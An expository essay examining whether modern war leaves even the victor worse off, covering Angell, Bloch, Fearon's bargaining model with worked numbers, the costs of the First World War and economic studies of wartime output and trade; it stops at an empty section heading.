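# Whether the destructiveness of modern war makes peace rational even for the winner

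## What the claim says and how destructive war must be for it to hold

The idea that modern war leaves even the winner worse off is more than a century old. The argument is that industrial societies are rich and easily wrecked, that modern weapons wreck them quickly, and that nothing a government could gain by fighting would outweigh its losses. The English journalist Norman Angell made the best-known case for this view shortly before the First World War, and other writers took it up again after 1918 and after the Cold War. If they were right, peace would no longer depend on goodwill, since even a government that hated its neighbour would have a selfish reason to leave it alone. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, has recently asked whether the losses from war would restrain AI systems in the same way.

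The strong claim is that even the side that wins a modern war ends up worse off than if peace had continued. *The Great Illusion*, a Project Syndicate commentary on Angell, attributes this claim to him, along with the point that losers lose the most. The comparison is between the victor after the war and the same country had there been no war. A country can therefore be richer ten years after its victory than it was on the day of the attack and still be poorer than ten years of peace would have made it.

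The arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg defended a narrower version of the claim in Boston Review in the years after the Cold War, limiting it to all-out conventional war between great powers. She argued that in earlier centuries the victor could recover its costs within a few years and then profit. In her view, the richest countries now have so much to lose, and depend so heavily on world financial markets, that even the winner might need decades to rebuild.

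### Three claims that resemble it

Some writers go further than Angell and hold that war ruins everyone. The Los Angeles Times' 1988 article *Dropping Out of the War System* quotes an earlier verdict that "the victor suffers from it equally with the vanquished". Forsberg similarly thought all-out nuclear war would devastate both sides. The strong claim requires much less destruction. The victor need only end up worse off than it would have been at peace, which can happen even if its cities are standing, its government is in power and it is far better off than the loser.

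Others argue from the historical record that attacking loses on average. Richard Ned Lebow's *Why Nations Still Fight* examines 88 wars and interventions since the Second World War. According to the political scientist John Mueller's summary of the book, most failed to achieve their military and especially their political goals. Because this evidence covers all attacks, including the many that fail, it leaves open whether the minority of attackers who win come out ahead. An attacker can also miss its goals without ending up worse off than it would have been in peace, though the two often go together.

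The last of the three is weaker than the strong claim and much better established. Suppose two states fight and a province changes hands. Both would have been better off if the province had changed hands in the same way without the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) calls this the *ex post* (after the event) inefficiency of war. It holds however small the costs of war and however large the gain, unless a state enjoys fighting for its own sake. Fearon then showed that, under broad conditions, some settlement is available before the war that would leave both sides better off than fighting. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025) describes how this inefficiency result changed the study of war from the mid-1990s. Scholars had explained wars by what the victor stood to gain, assuming that the gains exceeded the costs. They now ask why the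 two sides failed to strike a bargain.

If war ruins everyone, the strong claim follows. If the strong claim is true, attacking also loses on average, because an attacker that is worse off winning than staying at peace is even worse off losing. Neither inference works in reverse. The inefficiency result doesn't depend on any of these claims, since it can hold even if the victor gains enormously.

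### War as a costly gamble

The [bargaining model](#) of war shows how much destruction each claim requires. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a simple version. Two sides, here called the attacker and the defender, dispute a stock of resources, such as territory, with a total value of 1. The attacker starts with a share q and the defender with 1 − q. If they fight, the attacker wins with probability p and the defender with probability 1 − p. Fighting destroys a share d of the stock, so the winner gets 1 − d and the loser gets nothing.

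The attacker can expect p(1 − d) from a war and the defender (1 − p)(1 − d), which add up to 1 − d. Peace leaves the two sides 1 to divide, and the inefficiency result depends entirely on this difference of d.

Let x be the share that a settlement would give the attacker. The attacker prefers the settlement to war if x is more than p(1 − d). The defender would keep 1 − x, and it prefers the settlement if 1 − x is more than (1 − p)(1 − d), which is to say if x is less than 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The settlements that both sides prefer to war therefore lie between

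p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

This is the bargaining range. Subtracting the lower end from the upper gives 1 − (1 − d), or simply d, so the range is exactly as wide as the share of resources that war would destroy. Its width does not depend on p. A strong attacker shifts the whole range in its own favour without closing it. (Goldstein's text has (1 − p)(1 − d) as the upper end, which is a slip: that is what the defender expects from war, and the attacker's largest acceptable share is whatever remains of the 1.)

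How the two sides bargain determines where in the range they settle. In Powell's version the defender makes the offer, and if it knows the attacker's strength it offers exactly p(1 − d), just enough that the attacker gains nothing by fighting. The defender keeps everything that peace saves, so it prefers conceding to fighting whenever d is above zero, however much it must concede. A different procedure would divide the saving differently, and Lake and Wan argue more generally that power affects who gains more from a settlement.

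Fearon's own version gives each side a separate cost of war. In his example, two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

The first of Fearon's three assumptions is that victory has some true probability, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The second is that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each would take half of what is at stake rather than an even chance of all or nothing. Most leaders who want to keep their territory and their office probably meet that condition, though Fearon names Hitler as a possible exception. If the two sides actually dislike risk, the range of settlements they both prefer to war widens, and some settlement would be better than war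 even if fighting caused no losses.

The remaining assumption, that the parties can divide what they are quarrelling over, looks the most doubtful. Two princes, for example, cannot both be king of Spain. Fearon replies that money and concessions on other matters can make almost any dispute divisible. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon concedes that nationalism has made such trades harder than they were for eighteenth-century princes, but he attributes this to domestic politics and convention. That seems right, but a government that would fall if it sold a province may still be unable to make the trade.

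### An example with numbers

Suppose the resources total 100, the attacker holds 50 of them, and it would win a war with probability 0.7. The table shows the attacker's prospects as war becomes more destructive.

| Share of resources destroyed (d) | What the attacker expects from war | What it has if it wins | Attacker's share in settlements both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 90 | 63 to 73 |
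| 20% | 56 | 80 | 56 to 76 |
| 30% | 49 | 70 | 49 to 79 |
| 40% | 42 | 60 | 42 to 82 |
| 50% | 35 | 50 | 35 to 85 |
| 60% | 28 | 40 | 28 to 88 |

Any d above zero leaves room for a settlement. Attacking is worse on average for the attacker than keeping its 50 only if war destroys more than two sevenths (about 29%), the point where 70 × (1 − d) falls to 50. The strong claim is true of this attacker only if war destroys more than half, which makes even certain victory worse than keeping the 50.

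If war destroys 20% of the total, the attacker expects 56 from war and holds 50, so it would rather fight than leave things as they are. Powell calls a state in this position dissatisfied. The defender expects only 24 from war. Both would do better than fighting if the defender handed over between 6 and 26. A transfer of 16, for instance, would leave the attacker with 66 and the defender with 34, each 10 more than it could expect from fighting. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom quote a more general claim that wars usually leave both parties worse off than if the expected loser had compensated the expected victor.

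"Peace is rational" can therefore mean peace with concessions. In this case, both sides benefit from a peace in which the weaker pays the stronger not to attack, though the arithmetic doesn't make that fair. To argue that war's destructiveness keeps existing borders safe, one must show both that war is inefficient and that the attacker expects less from war than it already has. Here, the second condition requires destruction above 29%.

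When war destroys between 29% and 50%, peace is rational even though the strong claim is false. At 40%, a winning attacker would finish with 60, more than the 50 it started with. Attacking would still have been a bad decision, because the attacker faced a 30% chance of losing everything and could expect only 42 on average. A list of victors who profited would therefore refute the strong claim, but it would not show that attacking was a good decision.

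The thresholds depend heavily on what each side already holds. If an attacker holds a share q of the resources and wins with probability p, attacking is worse on average than the status quo when the share destroyed, d, exceeds 1 − q/p. Even certain victory is worse when d exceeds 1 − q. An attacker whose share equals its chance of victory, for example one with half the resources and an even chance, loses on average from any war that destroys anything. An attacker that holds 10 of the 100 would profit from certain victory until the destruction passed 90%, so the prospect of destruction is least likely to deter states with little to lose. For the strong claim to hold whichever side wins, d must exceed the larger of the two shares, which in this model is always at least 50%.

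If the two sides agree about p, at most one can be dissatisfied. If both expected more from war than they now hold, their expectations would add up to more than 1, but war leaves only 1 − d to divide.

That 50% is a share of the resources in dispute, not of national wealth. Real wars also destroy lives, factories and credit that were not in dispute. Fearon's version allows for this by measuring each side's costs against what it could gain. If two states have little to win from each other, their costs count as large even when neither expects much damage, and those costs can exceed the value of the whole prize. The same amount of damage could meet the strong claim's condition in a war over a strip of desert but fall far short of it in a war over a continent.

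### The peace with which war is compared

So far the comparison has mostly been with the status quo, the division of resources on the day before the attack. Two other common baselines are a negotiated settlement and the future that the parties expect if no one attacks. Whether a war counts as a gain or a loss can depend on which baseline is used.

The Winter War shows why it matters whether a war's outcome is compared with the status quo or with a settlement. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland, the Finns refused, and Soviet forces attacked on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland sued for peace and gave up more land than Moscow had originally asked for. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers had been killed. Compared with the status quo, the Soviet Union gained all the land it took in exchange for those lives. Whether it was better off depends on how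 a government weighs land against soldiers' lives, and Stalin's government put little value on the lives. Compared with a settlement on the original terms, the Soviet Union gained only the additional land for the same losses, which is a far worse result. But Finland had refused those terms, and a settlement is a fair baseline only if the other side would have agreed to it.

Even if the inefficiency result holds, a winner can end up better off than under any settlement the loser would have accepted. In the example with 20% destruction, a victorious attacker ends with 80, while the defender would have conceded at most 76 beforehand. But when the attacker had to choose, fighting had an expected value of only 56, so it could not expect to beat the best settlement.

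A state that expects to decline can gain from war even when victory would leave it with less than it has now. Suppose war would destroy 55% of the resources. Certain victory would leave the attacker with 45, and an attack would yield 31.5 on average. Both are less than the 50 it holds, so the strong claim is true against the status quo. But if the attacker expects its rival to reduce its holdings to 30 within a decade, both results are better than that future. A war begun for this reason is a preventive war, one started now by a side that expects to be weaker later. Goldstein's two examples are Israel's strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and the outbreak of the First World War, which some scholars trace to Germany's wish to stop Russia from gaining in relative power.

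A state's expected decline does not remove the bargaining range. Fearon points out that the rising side has good reason to prevent an attack while it is still weak by making concessions and promising more later, but it may not keep those promises. Peace also requires continued military spending, and Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if arming indefinitely to deter a threat would cost more than trying to eliminate it.

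Read literally, "had peace continued" refers to this third baseline, because power keeps shifting during peace and armies still need paying. Writers who defend the strong claim tend to mean the status quo instead. That does no harm when the two futures look alike, but it is misleading when one side fears what is coming, which is when governments are most likely to consider attacking.

This does not show how large d has been in actual wars, or what share of the damage fell on the winner. The model also assumes that victory delivers the whole prize. A conqueror that cannot tax, govern or hold what it has taken has won much less than 1, so the strong claim holds at a lower level of destruction. The comparison can restrain those who decide on war only if they are able to act on it. Fearon set aside leaders who misjudge the costs and those who leave their citizens to bear them. Even without such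 leaders, two rational governments may fail to reach a settlement because each hides its strength or because neither can trust the other to keep its word.

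## Bloch and Angell: two arguments that victory no longer pays, and the test of 1914–1918

The strong claim had two prominent defenders before 1914. Ivan (or Jean de) Bloch, a Warsaw banker, argued that a war between great powers would ruin every country in it before any army could win. Norman Angell argued that even a quick victory would gain the winner nothing worth having. In the bargaining model's terms, Bloch thought that d, the share of resources that war destroys, had become enormous. Angell's argument could hold even if d were small, because he denied that a conqueror could take over the loser's share.

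### Bloch: why neither army could win

Bloch had made his fortune building railways of military importance in the Russian Empire. Herrmann (2016) reports in *The Great War* that Bloch once asked, on behalf of Warsaw's merchants, how the authorities meant to protect the city in a war, and found that the plans made no provision for feeding, evacuating or treating its inhabitants. He spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war. The English abridgement of 1899, *Is War Now Impossible?*, sets out his argument in a long conversation with the journalist W. T. Stead.

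Bloch's argument starts with firearms. A soldier could now fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and Bloch reckoned the current rifle was five times as deadly as the French rifle of that year. Its bullets flew almost flat, so they could hit anyone along their path, not only where they came down. Smokeless powder hid the shooter. A shell now burst into 240 pieces, compared with 19 to 30 in 1870. Bloch's overall figures for artillery are less trustworthy, because he says French guns were 116 times as deadly as in 1870 but elsewhere in the same conversation puts the improvement at 12 to 15 times.

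These changes favoured the defender, who could shoot from a trench while the attacker crossed open ground. Bloch cited one estimate that 100 entrenched men could hit 336 of 400 attackers crossing a 300-yard zone of fire, and another that a successful attack needed eight times the defender's numbers. Both armies would therefore dig in, separated by a belt of ground about a thousand paces wide that nobody could cross alive.

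Wars would then take a long time to decide. A well-defended fortress would take at least 120 days to capture, and every frontier had several. Bloch cited the Prussian field marshal Moltke's opinion that a war could not be settled in under two years. He also worked through a German and Austrian invasion of Russia, assuming that the invaders had 1.4 million men for the attack and Russia had 2.38 million in all. He concluded that an advance on Moscow would take at least two years, and that the longer the war lasted, the better it would be for Russia.

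Meanwhile the countries behind the armies would be running out of money and food. A war between the two European alliances would put about ten million men under arms. Supporting each man at eight shillings a day would cost £4 million a day in total, or £1.46 billion a year, more than the £1.25 billion Bloch estimated for all Europe's wars from Waterloo to 1878. Governments would have to borrow while securities were losing a quarter to a half of their value, and then print money. Rising prices could push the daily cost of a soldier towards 20 shillings.

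Bloch worried more about food. In 1895 Germany's own harvest would have left it without bread for 102 days of the year, and Britain grew only enough for three months. Mobilisation would take half of Germany's able-bodied farm workers, and the army would take over the railways that carried food to the towns. The industrial districts, which grew the least food and had the most socialists, would go hungry first. He expected famine and revolution to end the war.

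Bloch argued that a great war would bring, "even upon the victorious Power, the destruction of its resources" and the break-up of its society. This is the strong claim in an extreme form. When he called war impossible, he meant that no modern state could fight a great war through to victory without ruining itself. He accepted that governments might still try, and he excluded colonial campaigns and frontier clashes from his claim.

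He also compared war with a negotiated settlement. He put the cost of the American Civil War at £1 billion and claimed that the United States could have bought the freedom of every slave for £160 million, at £200 each. The reasoning anticipates Fearon's inefficiency result, but £160 million would have freed only 800,000 slaves at that price, and the 1860 census counted nearly four million. Freeing them all would have cost almost £800 million, not far below his estimate for the war. The slave owners would also have had to agree to sell, and their states seceded over the prospect of much milder restrictions.

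### Angell: why the winner could not take the wealth

*The Great Illusion*, which Angell first published in 1909 and expanded with each edition, is about credit and trade. Angell accepted that Roman and medieval conquerors had profited from slaves, booty and land. He thought the previous forty years had changed this for industrial countries. Their people lived by exchange with strangers, often across frontiers, and much of their wealth consisted of promises to pay. A factory was valuable because banks would lend to it, suppliers trusted it and customers had money.

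Angell asked what would happen if a German army emptied the vaults of the Bank of England. Depositors would rush to every other British bank, and all of them would stop paying. Merchants throughout the world held bills payable in London, and these would become worthless. German firms depended on the same credit, so they would fail too, and German bankers would press their own government to return the stolen property. Angell thought German trade would lose many pounds for every pound taken, partly because the Bank's stock of gold was small compared with the business that depended on it.

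Angell argued that a conqueror that confiscated property would destroy much of what it hoped to take and damage its own economy, while one that respected property would gain nothing, because the inhabitants would still own everything. He compared annexation to multiplying by x and then dividing by x, since the new territory brings its owners with it. For example, Londoners would be no richer if London annexed the county of Hertford.

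A critic in the *Daily Mail* replied that Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany took from France in 1871, was worth £66 million to the Germans. Angell answered that the people of the province still owned their property. They contributed about £1 million a year to the imperial treasury, the same per head as Prussia, and Germany bore the cost of holding the territory.

This is a good argument about the average German, but a weaker one about the German state. Annexing Alsace-Lorraine also gave the state conscripts and iron ore and denied both to France. Germany chose to tax the conquered and its own citizens equally, and a harsher government could have taken more from the conquered.

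If Angell was even roughly right, the strong claim requires far less destruction than the 50% in the earlier example. Suppose the attacker, which held 50 of the 100 units, could extract only a tenth of the other 50 after victory. It would have 55 units before destruction, and would end with less than its original 50 if the war destroyed more than about 9% of the total. If it could extract nothing, any destruction would make victory a loss.

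The indemnity of 1871 was the obvious counterexample. France paid Germany £200 million, and the economist Robert Giffen calculated that Germany gained a net £174 million from the war while France lost £700 million. Angell replied that Giffen's figures left out later military spending. France enlarged its army, so Germany kept at least 100,000 extra men under arms for forty years at a cost of about £200 million, more than its gain from the war.

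He also argued that the money did harm by raising German prices, which handicapped exporters, and by feeding the speculation that collapsed in 1873. Throughout 1875 the bank rate was 3% in Paris and between 4% and 6% in Berlin. Between 1872 and 1877 deposits in German state savings banks fell by about a fifth, while French deposits rose by about a fifth. In 1879 Bismarck told the Reichstag that France was coping better with the bad times.

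It is fair to count the cost of the larger army, because the war led to it. The financial evidence is less persuasive. The crash of 1873 also hit Vienna and New York, which had received no indemnity, and German industry went on to outgrow French industry. Angell granted that the trouble over prices and competing imports was a real problem only for protectionists. A country willing to take payment in foreign goods is richer for receiving them. The Franco-Prussian War is therefore still an awkward case for his argument.

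### Objections from Mahan and others

Angell also pointed to the bond prices of small states. Belgium's 3% bonds stood at 96 and Germany's at 82, while Norway's 3.5% bonds stood at 102 and Russia's at 81. Investors apparently trusted countries that could not defend themselves more than they trusted great military powers. Angell answered the objection that neutrality treaties kept the small states safe by saying that advocates of armaments usually dismissed treaties as waste paper. He conceded that Germany could end Belgium's independence but insisted that it would have to leave Belgian wealth alone. The bond prices cannot prove this, since they also depend on how much a government borrows and how well it manages its finances. Angell himself called them a rough and incomplete indication.

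The American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan was one of Angell's main targets. In a passage Angell quotes, Mahan argued that industry needs markets, that a nation must control those markets, and that control requires a navy with bases. Angell answered that Swiss merchants, who had no navy, were driving British merchants out of Canada, which Britain supposedly owned.

Mahan reviewed the book in 1912 and made a different objection. He argued that nations arm and fight much less for gain than out of ambition, self-respect and resentment of injustice. This view is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument about markets, but it is the more serious criticism, because proving that war is unprofitable will not restrain people who are fighting for other reasons.

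Angell replied to such arguments that conquest also failed to achieve moral ends. Germany could not make Canada German by capturing it. The quarrels between Catholics and Protestants, or between socialists and individualists, divided people within each country, so a war between countries could not settle them. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who wants to spread an ideal by force, but not to a government that fights to keep its independence or its standing among other powers.

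### Unprofitable, not impossible

In his preface to the 1912 edition of *The Great Illusion*, Angell states that his argument "is not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". Many people still remember him for saying that trade had made war impossible, a claim the book does not make, and so for being badly wrong in 1914. Wyne (2014), in *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion*, quotes a letter of March 1913 in which Angell called war between Britain and Germany "extremely likely". When the *New York Times* repeated the mistake in May 1915, Angell replied two days later that he had never written a book to prove any such thing. The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* makes the same correction.

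Angell was partly to blame for the confusion. Wyne cites Angell's biographer, Martin Ceadel, who thought the book's loose and alarmist language led readers to assume that the "illusion" was war itself. Wyne also reports, second-hand, that Angell said in 1914 that European powers would never fight each other again. If he did, he contradicted both his book and his 1913 letter.

Angell actually argued that war became more likely the longer people believed it was profitable. Each government said that it was arming only for defence, which implied that some neighbour had a reason to attack, supposedly to gain trade, colonies or land. Angell wanted to change public opinion throughout Europe so that fewer people would see a motive for attacking and governments would have less need to arm. The outbreak of war in 1914 could not refute this theory. A clearly profitable victory would have been much stronger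 evidence against it.

### How the fighting compared with Bloch's forecast

Bloch predicted the Western Front well. Few soldiers had expected it. In *The War of the Future*, the British officer Spears recalled "a complete surprise" in September 1914, when the German line stopped moving and dug in. According to a wartime commentary republished by HackerNoon, both sides had mostly failed to escape the situation Bloch foretold once Germany's first rush failed. The main exception it gave was the Eastern Front, where the Germans drove the Russians back through Poland before the lines settled again.

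Bloch overestimated the defender's advantage, however. Herrmann gives the losses in five months on the Somme in 1916 as 420,000 British, 204,000 French and 465,000 German soldiers killed, wounded, missing or captured. The attackers gained only a few miles of ground and lost about four men for every three the defenders lost. That ratio is far lower than Bloch's trench calculation implied, partly because the Germans also lost men to artillery fire and in their own counterattacks.

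The war did last more than two years, and hunger and revolution did help to end it. Herrmann thinks the fall of the monarchies in St Petersburg, Berlin and Vienna vindicated Bloch. But Bloch had expected Russia to hold out best because it grew more than enough food, and it collapsed first. Bread ran short in Petrograd in early 1917 largely because the railways could not deliver it. Bloch had recognised this danger but thought it more serious for Russia's neighbours.

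Bloch was also wrong about money. The belligerents taxed, borrowed and printed their way through more than four years of fighting, and the Allies could draw on American credit. In 1918 the Allied armies broke the deadlock and forced Germany to ask for an armistice. British and French society did not break up, so Bloch's extreme version of the strong claim failed for the two main European victors, though the ordinary version could still be true of them.

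### What Britain and France gained and lost

The United Kingdom lost roughly 750,000 soldiers and France nearly 1.4 million. Britain's national debt rose from about £0.7 billion to more than £7 billion. By various estimates, it lost between about a tenth and a quarter of its foreign investments, and it ended the war owing the United States more than $4 billion. France had placed about a quarter of its foreign investments in Russia, and the Bolsheviks repudiated the Russian state's debts in 1918. Much of the fighting took place in France's industrial north-east and ruined mines, factories and farmland there.

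Reparations covered little of this. In 1921 the Allies set Germany's bill at 132 billion gold marks, but Germany had paid only around 20 billion by 1932. The Allies had agreed that France should receive 52% and the British Empire 22%. Those shares of everything Germany paid come to about £0.5 billion for France and £0.2 billion for the Empire. Actual receipts differed somewhat, because payments to Belgium and for the occupying armies had priority. Even so, reparations could have repaid only about 3% of the increase in Britain's debt. Germany also borrowed heavily from American lenders during the 1920s and later defaulted on much of that debt.

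France also recovered Alsace-Lorraine, Britain and France both acquired former German and Ottoman territories, and the German battle fleet no longer threatened Britain. These gains hardly seem worth the losses, unless the alternative to fighting was much worse than the peace of July 1914.

The United States and Japan did much better. About 117,000 American soldiers died, but the United States went from being a net debtor to being the world's leading creditor. Japan lost only a few hundred men. It captured the German-held port of Tsingtao in China, which it gave back in 1922, and kept Germany's islands in the North Pacific. Its exports boomed while European manufacturers were busy with the war.

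Neither the United States nor Japan fought on its own soil, and much of their gain came from selling to countries at war. The United States earned a good part of its gain before joining the war in April 1917. Their prosperity is evidence that a country can profit from a great war, but much weaker evidence that it can profit by fighting in one. The clearest gain from fighting itself is Japan's capture of Germany's Pacific islands, which succeeded because Germany was too busy in Europe to defend them.

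### Which peace was available?

The strong claim is true of both Britain and France when the war is compared with the status quo of July 1914, and probably also when it is compared with a negotiated settlement. Britain proposed a conference over the crisis between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and almost any compromise would have left Britain and France better off than the war did. But Germany turned the conference down, so Britain could not choose this peace by itself.

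France had even less choice. Germany declared war on it on 3 August. To stay out, France would have had to abandon its Russian ally, and the German ambassador had instructions to demand the fortresses of Verdun and Toul as a guarantee of its neutrality. France's decision to fight should therefore be compared with submission. A country can be right to resist an attack even if victory leaves it far poorer than if the attack had never happened.

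Britain could have remained neutral, but it would then have faced whatever Europe a victorious Germany created. In September 1914 the German chancellor's office drew up aims that included permanently crippling France, reducing Belgium to a vassal and organising central Europe's economy under German leadership. If that was the real alternative, Britain may have been better off fighting and winning. Some historians answer that the programme dates from after Britain's entry and that Germany would have asked for less had Britain stayed out. That question remains open, and it is also unclear whether the strong claim holds when victory is compared with German domination.

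The attackers lost in 1914–18, so the war also provides little evidence of what a successful attacker would have gained. Germany did defeat Russia and took control of vast territories under the treaty of March 1918, but it held them for only eight months.

### How Angell's predictions fared

The collapse of reparations supports Angell's view that a large indemnity is hard to collect from an industrial country, although France had paid a smaller one, imposed in 1871, in full and early. He was also right that war would shake credit everywhere. The London Stock Exchange closed at the end of July 1914, and the Bank of England raised its rate to 10% on 1 August. But the British government suspended payments on bills and guaranteed the banks' losses, and the panic passed within weeks. Financial ties were too weak to stop a war that governments were willing to finance.

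Angell's claim that Germany would have to leave Belgian wealth untouched was wrong. During the occupation Germany imposed heavy levies, removed machinery and deported more than 100,000 workers. After the war the Allies confiscated German merchant ships and private property abroad without wrecking their own finances. Angell assumed that the conqueror would still depend on the victim's credit, but years of war and blockade had already ended that dependence. These seizures do not establish that conquest was profitable, and later occupations provide better evidence that it can be.

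Angell's account of why wars start also looks incomplete. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia mainly because its leaders feared for the survival of their empire, and Germany backed it partly from fear of Russia's growing strength. These fears would have remained even if every minister in Vienna and Berlin had accepted that conquest was unprofitable, so Mahan's objection fits the outbreak of war in 1914 better than Angell's account does.

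Bloch had hoped that governments would give up war once they understood how ruinous it would be, since he believed no nation would willingly commit suicide. But he warned in his preface that the ruinousness of war was no sufficient guarantee against it. He also told Stead about a French minister who had appointed economists to study how civilians would get bread in wartime. The military authorities objected, and the inquiry stopped.

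But ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Helmuth von Moltke, the field marshal's nephew and chief of the German general staff in 1914, wrote days before the fighting began that a general war would wreck the civilisation of most of Europe for decades. Yet he had urged Germany to fight sooner rather than later, because he expected Russia to become too strong to beat.

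## What wars have cost the side that won

The First World War is a single case, so it cannot show how victors usually fare. Economists have gathered records of hundreds of wars and compared each country's output with its prewar trend. Their estimates of the damage are rough, but the heaviest losses fall on the countries where the fighting takes place, including some on the winning side.

### How much output falls, and where

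*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) covers wars between 1870 and 2023, using economic data from 60 countries that together produce about nine tenths of the world's output. It examines what happens in a war site (a country where the fighting takes place), in countries that send forces to fight elsewhere, and in countries that stay out.

The standard databases record who fought each war but not where. For wars between states, the team located 1,737 battles, mostly from a military encyclopedia, and added up the dead, wounded, missing and captured in each country. They divided this total by the country's prewar population to measure the war's intensity there. They ignored naval battles and fighting on remote islands, so Pearl Harbor does not make the United States a war site. As a check, they had the language model GPT-4 list the countries that had seen major battles. Its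 list included 58 that theirs did not, and historical sources confirmed only five of these.

In a war with casualties of 2% of the population, which the team treats as average, output at the war site falls almost 10% below its earlier trend by the fourth year. It is still about 5% below trend after eight years and takes about twelve to recover fully, although the average war lasts three. The output lost over those twelve years adds up to roughly 60% of one year's output. Prices rise to about 20% above trend.

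On average, output does not fall in countries that fight only abroad. They increase military spending by up to 2.5% of national output, as much as countries where the fighting takes place, and the team suspects that this spending makes up for the trade they lose.

A war with average casualties is much worse than a typical war, because a few extremely bloody wars raise the average. In wars between states, casualties averaged 3.5% of the war site's population, but the median was 0.26%. Estimated output losses are roughly proportional to casualties, so the median war would cost its site little more than 1% of output, while a war with casualties of 3.5% would cost about 17%.

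Earlier drafts of the paper gave much larger losses, probably because the published version includes many smaller wars. *Price of War* (2024), an early version, covered large wars between states and put the fall in output at 30%. A September 2024 version by Müller, Mutschler, Schularick and their co-authors put it at 20% for wars between states. The published paper, which puts it at 10%, adds 469 cases of civil, colonial and independence wars to 225 cases from wars between states. Casualties in the added cases averaged only 0.74% of the population. The drop from 30% to 10% therefore doesn't mean that big wars were less destructive than the team first thought.

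These losses are harder to attribute to war, since a failing economy might itself lead to war. Civil wars do seem to start this way, as they tend to follow slow growth and rising inflation. For wars between states, the team read historical accounts of why each one began and found only six in which a short-term economic crisis played an important part. Leaving those six out hardly changed the results.

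Expectations are more of a problem because they can make a country's past trend a poor baseline. If a country attacks its neighbour because the neighbour is about to grow quickly, a comparison with the neighbour's past trend understates what the war cost the neighbour. If the attacker expected its own economy to decline, a comparison with its own past trend makes attacking look more harmful than it was.

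### Does location matter more than victory?

Few studies separate the effect of winning from the effect of fighting abroad. Federle and colleagues do so for wars between states by comparing winners with losers, both among countries where the war took place and among those that fought elsewhere. Losers did worse in both groups. But winners still suffered falling output and rising prices if the war took place on their soil, while winners that fought abroad on average did not. Even in countries that lost a war abroad, output fell by no more than about 6%, far less than in countries that lost at home.

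A simple comparison of winners with losers would be misleading, because some of the apparent benefit of winning is the benefit of fighting on someone else's land. In the sample, the winner fought only abroad in 117 of the 144 victories with output data (81%), while the loser did so in 30 of the 57 defeats (53%).

In an earlier study of almost two centuries of wars, Maxim Chupilkin and Zsóka Kóczán separated winners from losers, those who started wars from those who did not, and wars at home from wars abroad. Naked Capitalism's *The Economic Consequences of War* (2022) reports their main result, that wars at home account for the falls in output per person. After some wars abroad, output per person rose relative to that of similar countries.

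*War Diminishes Global Economic Growth*, a Peace Science Digest summary of research by Olaf de Groot and colleagues, reports that rich countries in North America, Europe and Oceania gained economically from taking part in conflicts. But it also reports that the world's output would have been 12% higher without any conflict since 1970.

Where a war is fought probably predicts economic loss better than who wins, but the evidence is not conclusive. Federle and colleagues don't report a formal test of which matters more, and they have output data for only 27 winning war sites. Their result for countries fighting abroad has also changed between drafts. Naked Capitalism's *Mapping the Economic Costs of War* (2024) describes an earlier version, in which war harmed the economies of these countries slightly more than those of countries that stayed out. The published paper also finds that fighting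 abroad is costly for a country that traded heavily with the war site.

Human losses in the Second World War also fit the pattern. In *Collateral Damage*, Glick and Taylor (2005) estimated these losses by counting each death as the loss of a worker's average earnings and each serious injury as half that. The table shows their results as the share of national output lost each year.

| Country | Result | Fighting on its own soil | Human losses, as a share of yearly output |
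|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Won | Yes, for over three years | 24.8% |
| Yugoslavia | Won | Yes, under occupation | 22.6% |
| Germany | Lost | Yes, near the end, and heavy bombing | 16.7% |
| Hungary | Lost | Yes, near the end | 10.5% |
| Japan | Lost | Okinawa, and heavy bombing | about 8% |
| China | Won | Yes, for eight years | about 5% |
| France | Won | Yes, in 1940 and 1944–45 | 3.3% |
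| Britain | Won | Bombing only | 1.7% |
| United States | Won | Outlying islands only | 0.7% |

The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, though victorious, suffered proportionally greater losses than any of the defeated countries listed. The two victors with the smallest losses had no fighting on their home territory. China is harder to classify because its 19.7 million lost workers (the dead plus half the wounded) were a smaller share of a huge population. The civilian figures are rough, partly because Glick and Taylor had to estimate the number of wounded in some cases.

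Federle and colleagues also found that the country that starts a war is much less likely to become a war site. Under the strong claim, the expected destruction should deter potential attackers, but they are the countries most likely to fight on someone else's territory. Most of the destruction then falls on the victim, whose losses will deter an attacker only if the attacker wanted what it destroys or if the victim can strike back at the attacker's territory.

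### Trade with the enemy and with everyone else

Angell argued that a country's enemies are also its customers. Glick and Taylor used trade records for 172 countries between 1870 and 1997 to test how much this matters. They compared trade between the same two countries in war and in peace, allowing for changes in their size and wealth. War cut trade between enemies by more than 80%. Five years after the fighting ended, it was still 42% lower than in peacetime, and after eight years it was 21% lower. In the two world wars, trade between enemies almost disappeared.

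War also hurt neutral countries, whose trade with countries at war fell by about 12% in an average war, by 42% in the First World War and by 65% in the Second.

Glick and Taylor converted lost trade into lost income using an existing estimate of how much trade raises a country's output. They estimated that the trade lost because of the First World War was equivalent to the countries at war losing 3.4% of their income every year from then on. Their human losses, measured the same way, were about as large. Neutral countries lost more from reduced trade, 6.8%, because most were small and had relied on trade with the large countries now at war.

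These figures depend on how much trade raises income, which economists know only roughly. Glick and Taylor also consider lower values reasonable, and these reduce the First World War's cost to world income through lost trade from 4.35% a year to between 1.1% and 2.2%. That is still a large loss, and the usual accounts of the war's cost leave it out.

The estimates support Angell's view that war damages the victor's commerce, and victory does not quickly repair the damage. But a country deciding whether to join a war between others will lose trade either way, so it should count only the extra losses from joining. A potential attacker can't discount its losses this way, because without its attack there might be no war.

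### How quickly countries recover

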